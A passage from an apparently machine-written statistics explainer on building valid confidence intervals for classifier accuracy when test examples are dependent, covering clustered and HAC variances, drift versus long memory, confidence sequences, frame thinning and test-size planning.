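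Qiu estimated the correlation within clusters, ρ, from other data and multiplied the width of the ordinary interval by √(1 + (M − 1)ρ), where M is the number of problems per cluster. For ten templates with ten problems each, ρ was 0.74 and the multiplier 2.77. The wider intervals had coverage of 93% to 98% on the concentrated GSM-Symbolic designs and 94% to 95% on SWE-bench, including the single-repository case. But with ten templates, coverage fell to 76% for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds.

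### Clustered intervals for F1

Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, extend cluster-robust variances to any metric that is a smooth function of the confusion matrix, the table of how often each true class receives each predicted label. The method has three steps:

1. For each cluster, count the examples in every cell of the confusion matrix and subtract the counts expected from the overall shares.
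2. Use these cluster totals to estimate how the cells of the overall matrix vary together.
3. Convert this into a variance for the metric, using the metric's rate of change with respect to each cell (the delta method).

For F1, this means replacing C − p̂ in the cluster-robust formula with the values uₜ that replaced the deviations in a HAC calculation. The theory requires independent clusters of limited size and a metric that isn't close to its minimum or maximum. It also requires all examples to have the same expected confusion matrix, which isn't the case if, for instance, people with longer recordings are systematically easier to classify.

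Their simulations used clusters of 100 to 300 examples and 2,000 repetitions per setting. With 50 clusters and equal correlation between all examples in a cluster, the clustered interval for accuracy had 94.2% coverage, compared with 19.6% for the naive interval. When the correlation instead faded along the sequence, the naive interval had 82.9% coverage. In both settings, neighbours had a correlation of 0.8 in the underlying normal variables, so lasting differences between clusters reduced the naive interval's coverage far more than serial dependence within them.

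The method is less reliable with few clusters or rare classes. With 25 clusters and equal correlation of 0.8, coverage for F1 was 92.5% when the classes were balanced and 85.7% when one class made up 20% of the examples. When a class made up 1% of the examples and the classifier was moderately accurate, coverage was 46.9% with 25 clusters and 81.7% with 200. Most examples of the rare class are in a few clusters, and many test sets don't include those clusters. Hong and colleagues use normal critical values. Using t values would reduce part of the shortfall in coverage at 25 clusters, but very little of the shortfall for rare classes.

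In an example with smartphone data, Hong and colleagues tested a small random forest on 25 people performing six activities. Its macro-F1 was 0.774, with a standard error of 0.004 if all windows were treated as independent and 0.020 if they were clustered by person. In a test of whether the score exceeded a benchmark of 0.755, the p-value was below 0.001 assuming independence and 0.18 with clustering. Hong and colleagues chose the benchmark to suit the small dataset, which partly explains why only the first result was significant, but the benchmark does not affect the fivefold difference in standard errors.

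### What one long recording can support

With a single recording, the cluster-robust variance is always zero, because the deviations from measured accuracy add up to zero. Cutting the recording into blocks gives a usable variance, but it estimates only V/N, since all blocks come from the same person on the same occasion. Shi and colleagues note that a single series supports only a conditional temporal target unless the evaluator makes further assumptions about the population.

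That target can still be useful. If the sequence is stationary, then for the same conditions an evaluator can give an interval for accuracy at further moments and test whether one classifier is better than another.

An interval for new people requires σₚ and σᵣ from other data, just as Qiu's correction requires ρ. If both are 5 points, as in the earlier example, a recording of 10,000 windows gives a margin of about ±14.0 points, and an endless recording would give ±13.9. (These margins assume normally distributed accuracies, which is doubtful when accuracy is 90%.)

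One recording can also refute a general claim. If a manufacturer promises at least 95% accuracy for every user in all conditions, a corrected interval of 88.2% to 91.8% from one user's recording contradicts the promise, although an interval of 96% to 98% would not confirm it.

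## What if accuracy drifts or the dependence does not die out?

HAC estimators and block methods assume that accuracy stays constant throughout the test and that the autocovariances have a finite sum. If accuracy changes, the variance estimate can be several times too large. If the autocovariances have no finite sum, the estimate is too small, and the shortfall gets worse as the test gets longer.

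### How drift imitates autocorrelation

Suppose a classifier's errors are independent, but its accuracy is 0.95 on the first 5,000 examples and 0.85 on the last 5,000. Measured accuracy is about 0.9, so the correctness indicators average 0.05 above it in the first half and 0.05 below it in the second. For two examples from the same half, the expected product of their deviations is 0.05² = 0.0025. Dividing by the variance, 0.09, gives a sample autocorrelation of about 0.028 at every short lag, due entirely to the change in accuracy.

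Casini, Deng and Perron (2021), in *Theory of Low Frequency Contamination from Nonstationarity and Misspecification*, prove that shifts in the mean add the same positive constant to the sample autocovariance at every lag, provided the lag is short compared with the sequence. For a test made up of stretches with constant accuracy, the constant is

d = Σ (share of one stretch) × (share of the other) × (difference in accuracy)²

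where the sum runs over all pairs of stretches. Here it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.0025.

Because the constant does not shrink as the lag grows, every additional lag raises the HAC estimate. With Bartlett weights, the expected variance inflation factor is 1.3 for K = 11, 4.6 for K = 130 and 14 for K = 500. Batch means with 20 blocks give about 16. Evaluators can usually increase K until the estimate levels off, but here it keeps rising until K is a sizeable fraction of n.

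If accuracy changed by the same amount at the same place in every repetition of the test, the true factor would be 0.97. The variance of an indicator is 0.0475 in the first half and 0.1275 in the second, which averages 0.0875, and the factor is this average divided by 0.09. The correct 95% interval for average accuracy runs from 89.4% to 90.6%, while the HAC interval with K = 130 runs from 88.7% to 91.3%.

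An interval that is too wide can hide real differences. Casini and colleagues show that tests based on an inflated variance, including the Diebold–Mariano test, can lose much of their power. The loss is greatest with long bandwidths, and the fixed-b critical values used with them are valid only for stationary data.

Their remedy is to estimate autocovariances within short windows, subtracting each window's average, and then average the estimates over the windows. The change then distorts only the windows that contain it. With windows of 1,000 examples and K = 130, the expected factor in this example falls from 4.6 to about 1.1. But the subtraction also removes slow variation that the interval should account for. For the video with slowly changing light, whose true factor is 6.5, it would lower the expected estimate from 3.4 to about 2.6.

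### Accuracy in the test period or in future periods

Whether the evaluator should subtract the change depends on the target. The table gives three 95% intervals for the same 10,000 indicators.

| What the change was | Target | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed part of the test period | Average accuracy over that period | 89.4% to 90.6% |
| A permanent deterioration | Accuracy from now on | 84.0% to 86.0% |
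| One of many random changes | Average accuracy over future periods | 26% to 100% |

The second interval uses only the last 5,000 examples. The third interval treats the two halves as two independent draws from a population of conditions, which leaves one degree of freedom and a critical value of 12.7. One sequence with one change provides almost no information about how often such changes occur or how large they are.

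If the evaluator knew that accuracy was redrawn every 5,000 examples, with equal chances of 0.95 and 0.85, the standard error would be 3.5 percentage points and the inflation factor about 140. The HAC estimate of the inflation factor, 4.6, is therefore far too low for future periods, although it is far too high for the period tested.

Crow and Miles make a similar distinction for communication systems. If a line switches between good and bad states at random, the error process is still stationary, and the switching is part of the dependence. They recommend splitting the data and comparing the parts when changes come at systematic times, such as sunrise, sunset or a change of staff shift.

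### Comparing segments chosen in advance

Their test takes k segments with nᵢ examples and error rate p̂ᵢ each, and uses the overall error rate p̂ and an overall variance inflation factor:

X² = Σ (p̂ᵢ − p̂)² / ( p̂(1 − p̂) × VIF/nᵢ )

In a long test with a constant error rate, X² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The factor comes from the two-state Markov chain fitted to all the data.

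The three groups of 20,000 telephone transmissions had 38, 0 and 14 errors. The estimated probability that an error is followed by another is 0.269 overall, so the inflation factor is 1.73. X² is 24.6, well above the 0.1% threshold of 13.8. Treating errors as independent would have given an X² of 42.6.

A companion test for the probability of an error after an error gave a statistic of 3.2, below its 5% threshold of 3.84. Crow and Miles therefore attribute most of the change to the error rate rather than the clustering. That conclusion is fragile because one group had no errors and the third had only 14. When they estimated the variances from the two groups with errors, the companion statistic rose to 6.2, a significant result.

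The test is reliable only if its inflation factor is accurate. In the video with changing light, accuracy is stationary, but the Markov chain gives a factor of 1.06 instead of 6.5. Comparing the two halves at the 5% level would then give a false positive about 43% of the time.

The chi-squared threshold is also valid only if the evaluator fixes the segments without looking at the results. Suppose an evaluator cuts a stationary test set into ten equal segments, then compares the best and the worst as if they were the only two. Even with the right inflation factor, a nominal 5% significance test will find a difference more than 60% of the time.

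A CUSUM test checks for a change in accuracy at an unknown point. It finds the largest gap between the running number of correct answers and a straight line from zero to the final total, then divides that gap by √(nV), where V is the long-run variance. The 5% critical value is 1.36. In the example with a drop from 0.95 to 0.85, the largest gap is about 250, so the statistic is 8.5 with the true variance, 3.9 with the HAC estimate for K = 130 and 2.2 for K = 500. The drop inflates the variance estimate, which lowers the statistic, so the test could miss a smaller drop.

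### Confidence sequences for average performance

Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, avoid stationarity altogether by changing the target. Their method compares two forecasters on a sequence of outcomes and accepts any bounded score, including 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With that score, the difference on example i is Dᵢ, the difference between two correctness indicators. The target after t examples is

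Δₜ = (1/t) × [ δ₁ + … + δₜ ], where δᵢ = E[ Dᵢ | the past ]

Each δᵢ is the difference in score expected just before outcome i, given the past. In this setup, the past includes both forecasts for example i and the true probabilities of its possible outcomes. The target is therefore an average over the examples that actually occurred, and it changes as the test goes on.

Given the past, Dᵢ − δᵢ has mean zero. These deviations are therefore uncorrelated, however strongly the Dᵢ themselves depend on each other, and their running sum is what probability theorists call a martingale. Bounds for martingales then give a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain their targets at once with a probability of at least 95%:

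P( Δₜ is in the interval at time t, for every t ) ≥ 0.95

An evaluator can look at the interval after every example and stop at any moment without invalidating it.

The simplest version needs only the range of the scores. The same argument works for one classifier's indicators, and the half-width is then

½ × √( (t + r) × ln( (t + r)/(0.0025r) ) ) / t

where the evaluator chooses r in advance. With r = 1,200, the half-width is 2.2 points after 5,000 examples and 1.5 points after 10,000. For the classifier whose accuracy dropped, the interval would be about 92.8% to 97.2% halfway through, when the target is 95%, and 88.5% to 91.5% at the end, when the target is 90%. The main method in the paper replaces the range with an estimate of the variance, which usually gives much narrower intervals.

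The drawback is that the target may be of little interest. In a two-state Markov chain with 90% accuracy and ρ = 0.8, the classifier is right with probability 0.98 after a correct answer and 0.18 after an error. If a lucky test gives a measured accuracy of 92%, these probabilities average about 91.6% over that test, so the target has risen too. The coverage guarantee of a confidence sequence applies to this 91.6%, not to the 90% that the classifier would achieve in the long run.

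The target also depends on what we condition on. If the past includes the current input and that input determines the label, δᵢ equals Dᵢ and the target is the observed difference. Evaluators of classifiers will usually want to condition only on earlier examples, and the bound based on the range of the scores still holds if they do.

Choe and Ramdas tested their method on win probabilities for 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. Over most of the period after the first 10,000 games, forecasts derived from Las Vegas betting odds had a better average score than those of the website FiveThirtyEight. An average can hide regular exceptions, as in Choe and Ramdas's example of a forecaster who is slightly better than a rival every seventh day and much worse on all other days. A test would correctly reject the hypothesis that this forecaster is never better, but that result would be misleading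 because the rival is better overall, as the average score shows.

### Long memory

A sequence has long memory if its autocorrelations fall so slowly that their sum is infinite. The usual model is a power of the lag:

ρₕ ≈ A/hᵃ, with a between 0 and 1

(The sum is also infinite for a = 1, where it grows as the logarithm of n.) Putting this into the variance formula for accuracy and approximating the sum by an integral gives, for large n,

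Var(p̂) ≈ p(1 − p) × 2A / ( (1 − a)(2 − a) × nᵃ )

The standard error therefore shrinks as 1/n^(a/2) instead of 1/√n. For a = 0.5, halving the standard error takes 16 times as many examples instead of four.

Suppose the light in the video sometimes stays constant for so long that the autocorrelation of the indicators at lag h is 0.028/√h. The inflation factor is then 8.3 for 10,000 frames and 75 for a million. A hundred times as many frames makes the standard error only 3.3 times smaller, from 0.87 to 0.26 percentage points. The naive interval's coverage falls from about 50% to 18%. The coverage of a HAC interval with K = 1.3√n would fall from roughly 60% to about a third, because the lags beyond K, which it omits, contribute a growing share of the variance.

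### The 2026 study of conformal coverage

Zhai and colleagues also compared HAC with two other methods under long memory in their September 2026 study of prediction intervals. Each simulated value is a weighted sum of all past random shocks, with weights that fall as a power of a shock's age, and the forecast is always zero. The first n values set a cut-off meant to exceed 90% of absolute values, and the test uses the share of the next n absolute values that fall below it. The hypothesis of 90% coverage is true in every simulation, so every rejection is an error.

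In the setting where the autocorrelations of the indicators have a finite sum, block sampling, the moving-block bootstrap and HAC all approached the nominal level as n grew. The table shows how often a nominal 5% test rejected in the other two settings.

| Autocorrelation falls as | n | Block sampling | Moving-block bootstrap | HAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/h | 4,096 | 10.1% | 17.1% | 16.1% |
| 1/h | 65,536 | 5.9% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
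| 1/h | 1,048,576 | 4.3% | 13.0% | 12.9% |
| 1/h^0.4 | 4,096 | 13.9% | 32.1% | 27.5% |
| 1/h^0.4 | 65,536 | 7.9% | 37.2% | 35.6% |
| 1/h^0.4 | 1,048,576 | 5.7% | 44.4% | 43.8% |

With the slowest-decaying dependence and about a million points, a nominal 10% test had a rejection rate of 10.3% using block sampling, 51.8% using the moving-block bootstrap and 51.2% using HAC.

Block sampling works in four steps:

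1. Take every pair of adjacent windows within the first n values, each window about n^(2/3) long. For a million points, that is 10,321.
2. In each pair, repeat the whole procedure: set the cut-off on the first window and measure the share below it on the second.
3. Estimate the strength of the memory by comparing the variance of sums over √n values with that of sums over twice as many. This determines how fast errors shrink with length.
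4. Shrink the deviations from 90% found in step 2 accordingly, and reject if the deviation in the actual test is more extreme than the central 95% of them.

The fourth step explains most of the difference. With independent data, going from 10,321 data points to a million would make the errors ten times smaller. With the slowest decay, the same increase makes them only about 2.5 times smaller. The moving-block bootstrap joins randomly chosen blocks, so the correlation between distant blocks disappears and errors average out too quickly. The HAC estimate omits that correlation because it stops at lag 10,321. Both methods typically gave a 95% range 2.9 percentage points wide, while block sampling typically gave one 8.1 points wide. The true range was 9.7 points wide.

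Block sampling also preserves the shape of the observed share's distribution, which is not normal under such strong dependence, even in very long series. With a million points, the central 95% of the distribution ran from 84.3% to 94.0%, so it extended further below 90% than above it.

Evaluators cannot directly use these results to build an interval for an unknown accuracy. Zhai and colleagues measure every deviation from a known 90%, and their memory estimate relies on the simulated values having a known mean of zero. Evaluators would have to measure deviations from p̂ instead. Under long memory, the accuracies of blocks from the same recording are much closer to p̂ than p̂ is to the true accuracy. The method is better suited to testing a promised accuracy. The theory also assumes stationary data of a specific Gaussian form, and with 4,096 points the 5% test still rejected in 13.9% of cases.

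Their real example uses hourly electricity demand in New England. The 90% prediction intervals they set using data from 2024 contained 91.2% of the values in 2025. A test that ignored the dependence allowed 89.1% to 90.9%, so it rejected the hypothesis of 90% coverage, with a p-value below 0.01. A test using block sampling allowed 84.4% to 93.5% and did not reject it, with a p-value of 0.56.

The width of the second range depends on the memory estimate, and two estimates in the study differ. The one used for block sampling implies that the autocorrelation of the coverage indicators falls as about 1/h^0.5, which is long memory. Zhai and colleagues also used detrended fluctuation analysis, which removes a straight line from each short segment before measuring how variation grows with segment length. Its median result implies a decay of about 1/h^1.5, which has a finite sum. In their simulations,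 the first estimator overstated weak memory, which explains part of the difference. Slow drift in the forecast errors could explain the rest, because only the second method removes local trends.

### Can diagnostics tell drift from long memory?

Standard diagnostics respond both to drift and to dependence that does not die out, known as long memory. *On discriminating between long-range dependence and changes in mean* (2006) notes that most tests for long memory reject when a weakly dependent series has change points, and many tests for change points reject under long memory. The CUSUM test is one of these change-point tests. *Testing for Change in Stochastic Volatility with Long Range Dependence* (2017) credits Horváth and Kokoszka with showing in 1997 that long memory alters the test's behaviour in long series, so the usual critical value no longer applies.

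Drift and long memory are easy to confuse. A stationary sequence with long memory spends long periods above and below its average, which Benoit Mandelbrot named the Joseph effect, so its mean can appear to shift. Conversely, Casini and colleagues show that shifts in the mean produce the two usual signs of long memory: autocorrelations that do not die out and very strong variation at the lowest frequencies.

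An autocorrelation plot can still rule out some explanations. After the single drop in accuracy from 0.95 to 0.85, the expected autocorrelation is 0.028 at lag 1 and 0.027 at lag 130. In the video with changing light, it falls from 0.0275 to 0.007 over the same range. With 10,000 examples, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.01, but averaging over many lags could distinguish these two cases. It could not distinguish a single drop from long memory that decays very slowly.

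The 2006 paper proposes a more specific test, whose simplest null hypothesis is weak dependence with one change in the mean at an unknown point and whose alternative is long memory. According to *Estimation of the long-run variance of nonlinear time series* (2024), the test uses the larger of two CUSUM statistics and can have low power. Baek and Pipiras therefore developed a more powerful version, which first removes the estimated change and then measures the memory in what remains. A rejection shows that one change is not enough to explain the data, but it does not establish long memory, because two or three changes could also lead to a rejection.

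In *SiZer for time series*, Rondonotti, Marron and Park (2007) argue that no analysis of a single series can separate trend from dependence. They show strike data whose mean and spread appear to change over time, next to a very similar series from a stationary simulation. They picked the simulated series from a much longer run because it matched, so the example shows that such a resemblance is possible but not how common it is. They propose repeating the analysis under a range of assumptions, from treating almost all slow variation as trend to treating almost all of it as dependence, and showing every result.

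Evidence from outside the sequence of indicators can settle the question. If a log shows that someone moved the camera after frame 5,000, the evaluator has a change point that does not depend on the results. If accuracy drops at sunset in each of ten recordings, the cause is a daily schedule. If the drops come at different times, the recordings show how much accuracy varies between periods.

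## How long must a test recording be, and does denser sampling help?

Before a test, an evaluator can solve the variance formula for the number of examples that would give an interval of a chosen width. If the examples come from one recording, the width depends more on the recording's length than on the number of frames taken from it.

### From a margin of error to a number of examples

A 95% interval has a half-width of ε when 1.96 standard errors equal ε. Solving for n gives

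n = VIF × 1.96² × p(1 − p)/ε²

The part of the formula after the variance inflation factor (VIF) is the number of independent examples needed. For 90% accuracy and a half-width of one percentage point, it is 1.96² × 0.09/0.0001, or 3,458 after rounding up.

| Inflation factor | Examples needed for ±1 point | Length at 30 frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,458 | 1.9 minutes |
| 4 | 13,830 | 7.7 minutes |
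| 9 | 31,117 | 17.3 minutes |

Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. The evaluator also has to guess the accuracy in advance. If the guess is 90% and the accuracy turns out to be 85%, the test needs 42% more examples. Under long memory the rule fails, because the factor grows with n.

### Estimating the factor from a pilot recording

Evaluators usually get the factor from a pilot, a short recording made under the same conditions as the test. They run the classifier on it, label the examples and estimate the long-run variance of the correctness indicators. If the test will use only every k-th example, the factor is 1 + 2 × (ρₖ + ρ₂ₖ + ρ₃ₖ + …). In the running example, with ρ = 0.8, using every fifth example lowers the factor from 9 to 2.0.

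Short pilots give poor estimates of the variance inflation factor. In the running example, a pilot of 1,000 examples contains about 18 bursts of errors. A Bartlett estimate with K = 42 averages about 7.7 instead of the true 9, with a standard deviation of about 4. An evaluator whose estimate falls one standard deviation below that average would plan for about 12,800 examples instead of 31,117, and the margin would be ±1.6 points instead of the intended ±1.

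A short pilot can also miss slow correlations altogether, a risk noted in *pyerrors* (2022), a paper on software for analysing simulations. *Autocorrelations in Hybrid Monte Carlo Simulations* (2010) measured the effect by cutting one long particle-physics simulation into short runs. The standard method underestimated the error in every run, by up to a factor of two, which corresponds to an inflation factor four times too small. The paper recommends a deliberately high estimate that allows for correlation at lags the run is too short to measure. This is sensible when planning a test, because a high estimate adds some recording time but makes the interval less likely to be wider than planned.

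### Planning by the number of errors

When errors are rare, the evaluator may not know the error rate well enough to calculate n. Crow and Miles therefore recommend testing until a set number of errors have occurred. This works because, after s errors, the standard error divided by the error rate is about √(VIF/s), whatever the error rate is.

In their example, an engineer wants 90% confidence limits within about 50% of the error rate. If the trials were independent, the test would have to run until it had 12 errors. The engineer is confident that λ, the probability that an error is followed by another error, is at most 0.5. The inflation factor is therefore at most about (1 + 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 3, and the test should run until it has 3 × 12 = 36 errors.

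If the budget allows only 20,000 transmissions, the test stops there even with fewer errors. If λ is 0.5, the confidence interval's half-width would be 49% of the error rate with 35 errors, 68% with 20 and 101% with 10. Crow and Miles warn that a test with fewer than about ten errors gives very little information.

To estimate λ itself to within 0.1, also with 90% confidence, the engineer needs 68 errors. Crow and Miles suppose that such a test gives an estimate of 0.632, with limits of 0.536 and 0.729. These limits correspond to inflation factors of 3.3 and 6.4, so even 68 errors leave the required length of a later test uncertain by a factor of almost two. The estimate also exceeds the engineer's assumed maximum of 0.5, so stopping the test at 36 errors would have given a half-width of about 58% of the error rate instead of 50%.

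### The ceiling on denser sampling

Increasing the frame rate is a cheap way to get more examples, but it also moves them closer together. Suppose the correlation between correctness indicators t seconds apart is exp(−t/τ), so that it falls to 37% after τ seconds. If a recording of length T supplies one frame every Δ seconds, neighbouring indicators have a correlation of ρ = exp(−Δ/τ), and the effective sample size is

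(T/Δ) × (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

As Δ shrinks, the number of frames, T/Δ, grows, but the second factor approaches Δ/(2τ). The Δ cancels, so **the effective sample size cannot exceed about T/(2τ), however many frames the evaluator uses.** *The step scaling function of QCD at negative flavor number* uses the same rule for particle physics simulations, where N correlated measurements count as N/(2τ), with τ measured in simulation steps.

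For a ten-minute video with τ = 2 seconds, the ceiling on the effective sample size is 600/4 = 150. The table shows how close different frame rates come to this ceiling, and the margin of error at each rate for a classifier with 90% accuracy.

| Frames | Spacing | Inflation factor | Effective sample size | Naive 95% margin (points) | Correct 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 | 1/30 s | 120 | 150 | ±0.4 | ±4.8 |
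| 600 | 1 s | 4.1 | 147 | ±2.4 | ±4.9 |
| 300 | 2 s | 2.2 | 139 | ±3.4 | ±5.0 |
| 150 | 4 s | 1.3 | 114 | ±4.8 | ±5.5 |
| 60 | 10 s | 1.01 | 59 | ±7.6 | ±7.6 |

Going from 300 frames to 18,000 narrows the correct interval by only 4%. The naive interval becomes almost eight times narrower.

The ceiling on effective sample size is higher if part of the randomness is new in every frame. In the earlier video with slowly changing light, for example, the 10,000 frames have an effective sample size of about 1,540. If outcomes remained independent given the light, doubling the frame rate would raise this to about 1,660, and no frame rate would raise it above about 1,810. Overlapping windows can add information for a similar reason, as shown by the 1.75-fold to 1.94-fold growth that Shi and colleagues measured.

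### When it pays to discard frames

Keeping only every k-th example, called thinning, does not make the accuracy estimate more precise. The full sequence contains k thinned sequences, one for each starting point, and the accuracy on all the examples is the average of their k accuracies. If the sequence is stationary, these accuracies all have the same variance, and their average cannot have a larger one. *Analyzing MCMC Output* (2019) cites several proofs of this result for Markov chain simulations.

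Thinning removes dependence only if the gaps between frames are long. With one frame every two seconds, neighbouring indicators have a correlation of 0.37, and the naive interval covers the true accuracy only about 82% of the time. The naive interval is accurate with one frame every ten seconds, but it is 59% wider than the correct interval from all 18,000 frames.

The benefit of thinning is less labelling. The evaluator in the example could label 300 frames instead of 18,000 and lose almost no precision. If the labels already exist, there is no reason to discard them.

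Owen (2015), in *Statistically efficient thinning of a Markov chain sampler*, works out the best spacing for a fixed budget. Owen's subject is simulation, where advancing the chain costs one unit and computing the quantity of interest costs θ units. In a classifier test, the corresponding costs are recording one more frame and labelling a frame. If ρₕ = ρʰ, keeping every k-th frame multiplies the precision per unit of cost by

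(1 + θ)/(k + θ) × (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) × (1 − ρᵏ)/(1 + ρᵏ)

When ρ = 0.99 and labelling a frame costs 100 times as much as recording it, labelling every 172nd frame is best, and it gives the same precision as labelling every frame for about 1/52 of the cost. Thinning helps whenever ρ is positive and θ, the ratio of labelling cost to recording cost per frame, is greater than (1 − ρ)²/(2ρ). For ρ = 0.8 this threshold is 0.025, so thinning helps if labelling a frame costs more than a fortieth as much as recording it.

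The exact spacing matters little. In Owen's example, using every 118th frame gives at least 95% of the best efficiency. Owen also repeats a suggestion to spend about half the budget on each of the two costs. Here that means using every 100th frame, which gives 90% of the best efficiency.

The formula can also help in choosing a recording length. For the video with τ = 2 seconds, a margin of ±1 point requires 3,458 effective examples. The table lists three ways to get them.

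| Spacing | Recording time | Frames to label |
|---|---|---|
| 1/30 s | 3 hours 51 minutes | 415,000 |
| 2 s | 4 hours 9 minutes | 7,480 |
| 5.5 s | 6 hours | 3,930 |

The last row is the best choice if labelling a frame costs as much as ten seconds of recording.

### Longer recordings, more recordings and more people

Recording for another ten minutes doubles the ceiling on the effective sample size from 150 to 300 and narrows the margin of error from ±4.8 to ±3.4 points. If the goal is to estimate accuracy on new recordings, adding separate recordings can help even more. Suppose true accuracy varies between recordings with a standard deviation of 5 points. One recording of 3 hours 51 minutes then gives a margin of almost ±10 points, whereas 23 ten-minute recordings give about ±2.3 points in nearly the same total time.

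Researchers in handwriting recognition faced the same choice between more examples and more sources. In *What size test set gives good error rate estimates?*, Guyon, Makhoul and colleagues (1998) showed that when the error rate is about 1%, 10,000 independent characters are enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the expected error rate is at most 1.25 times the observed one. With this many characters, a difference between two recognisers is significant if it is at least 0.3 times the observed error rate. They suggested collecting 100 characters from each of 100 writers.

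*Design of experiments for the NIPS 2003 variable selection benchmark* reduces their result to a rule of thumb, n = 100/p, where n is the number of test examples and p is the error rate. A test set of this size produces about 100 errors, so the standard error is about 10% of the error rate if the errors are independent.

Using 100 writers limits but does not eliminate the harm from errors that cluster by writer. If the correctness indicators for two characters by the same writer have a correlation of 0.01, the variance inflation factor (VIF) is 1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99, and the 10,000 characters give about as much precision as 5,000 independent ones. The rule of thumb then becomes 100 × VIF/p.

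Veres, Nixon and Carter, in *Is enough enough?*, start from similar assumptions and calculate the number of people separately. Their subject is gait recognition, which identifies people by the way they walk. In recordings of 115 people, the error rate varied from person to person with a standard deviation of about 4.4 points. For the same guarantee of 1.25 times the observed rate, the number of people needed is

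( 1.65 × 0.044/(0.2p) )²

They find that a test needs 1,294 people with 35 samples each if the expected error rate is 1%, and 144 people with 105 samples each if it is 3%. With only 100 people, the standard error would be 0.44 percentage points, nearly half of a 1% error rate.

The figure of 1,294 is probably too high, because it assumes that people would differ as much at an average error rate of 1% as they did in the original data, where the average was 1.5%. The numbers of samples per person are also less useful than they look. Veres and colleagues get them by multiplying the number of independent samples by 3, their estimate of the ratio of variance across people to variance within a person. But that estimate comes from data with about 19 samples per person. If all samples from a person are equally correlated, an inflation factor of 3 for 19 samples becomes about 13 for 105, so most of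 the additional samples would be redundant.

### What readers need to check an interval

Readers cannot recalculate a corrected interval from the accuracy and n alone. The table lists what they need, with entries for the running example. The estimates are the values a typical test would give.

| Item | Entry for the running example |
|---|---|
| Target | Accuracy at further moments under the conditions of this recording |
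| Ordering | 10,000 consecutive frames from one recording, without gaps |
| Autocorrelation plot | 0.8 at lag 1, 0.11 at lag 10, 0.01 at lag 20 |
| Bandwidth or block length | Bartlett weights with K = 130, from the rule 1.3√n |
| Effective sample size | About 1,160 |
| Naive 95% interval | 89.4% to 90.6% |
| Corrected 95% interval | 88.2% to 91.8% |
| Sensitivity to the bandwidth | 88.3% to 91.7% with K = 65; 88.2% to 91.8% with K = 260 |

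The plot should show the autocorrelation of the correctness indicators, or of their differences if the report compares two classifiers. It should extend at least as far as the bandwidth.

For sliding windows, Shi and colleagues also ask for the window length, the distance between window starts, how recording boundaries are handled, and the number of recordings or people. They keep the naive interval in the report as a reference. At 75% overlap, they repeat the analysis with half and twice their usual K.

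Even when software chooses the bandwidth, *Monte Carlo errors with less errors* recommends a similar check, plotting the estimated autocorrelation time against the number of lags and looking for a plateau around the chosen value.

The most useful addition is the sequence of correctness indicators, with timestamps and recording identifiers. The 10,000 indicators take up 1,250 bytes, and readers can use them to try any bandwidth or block length.
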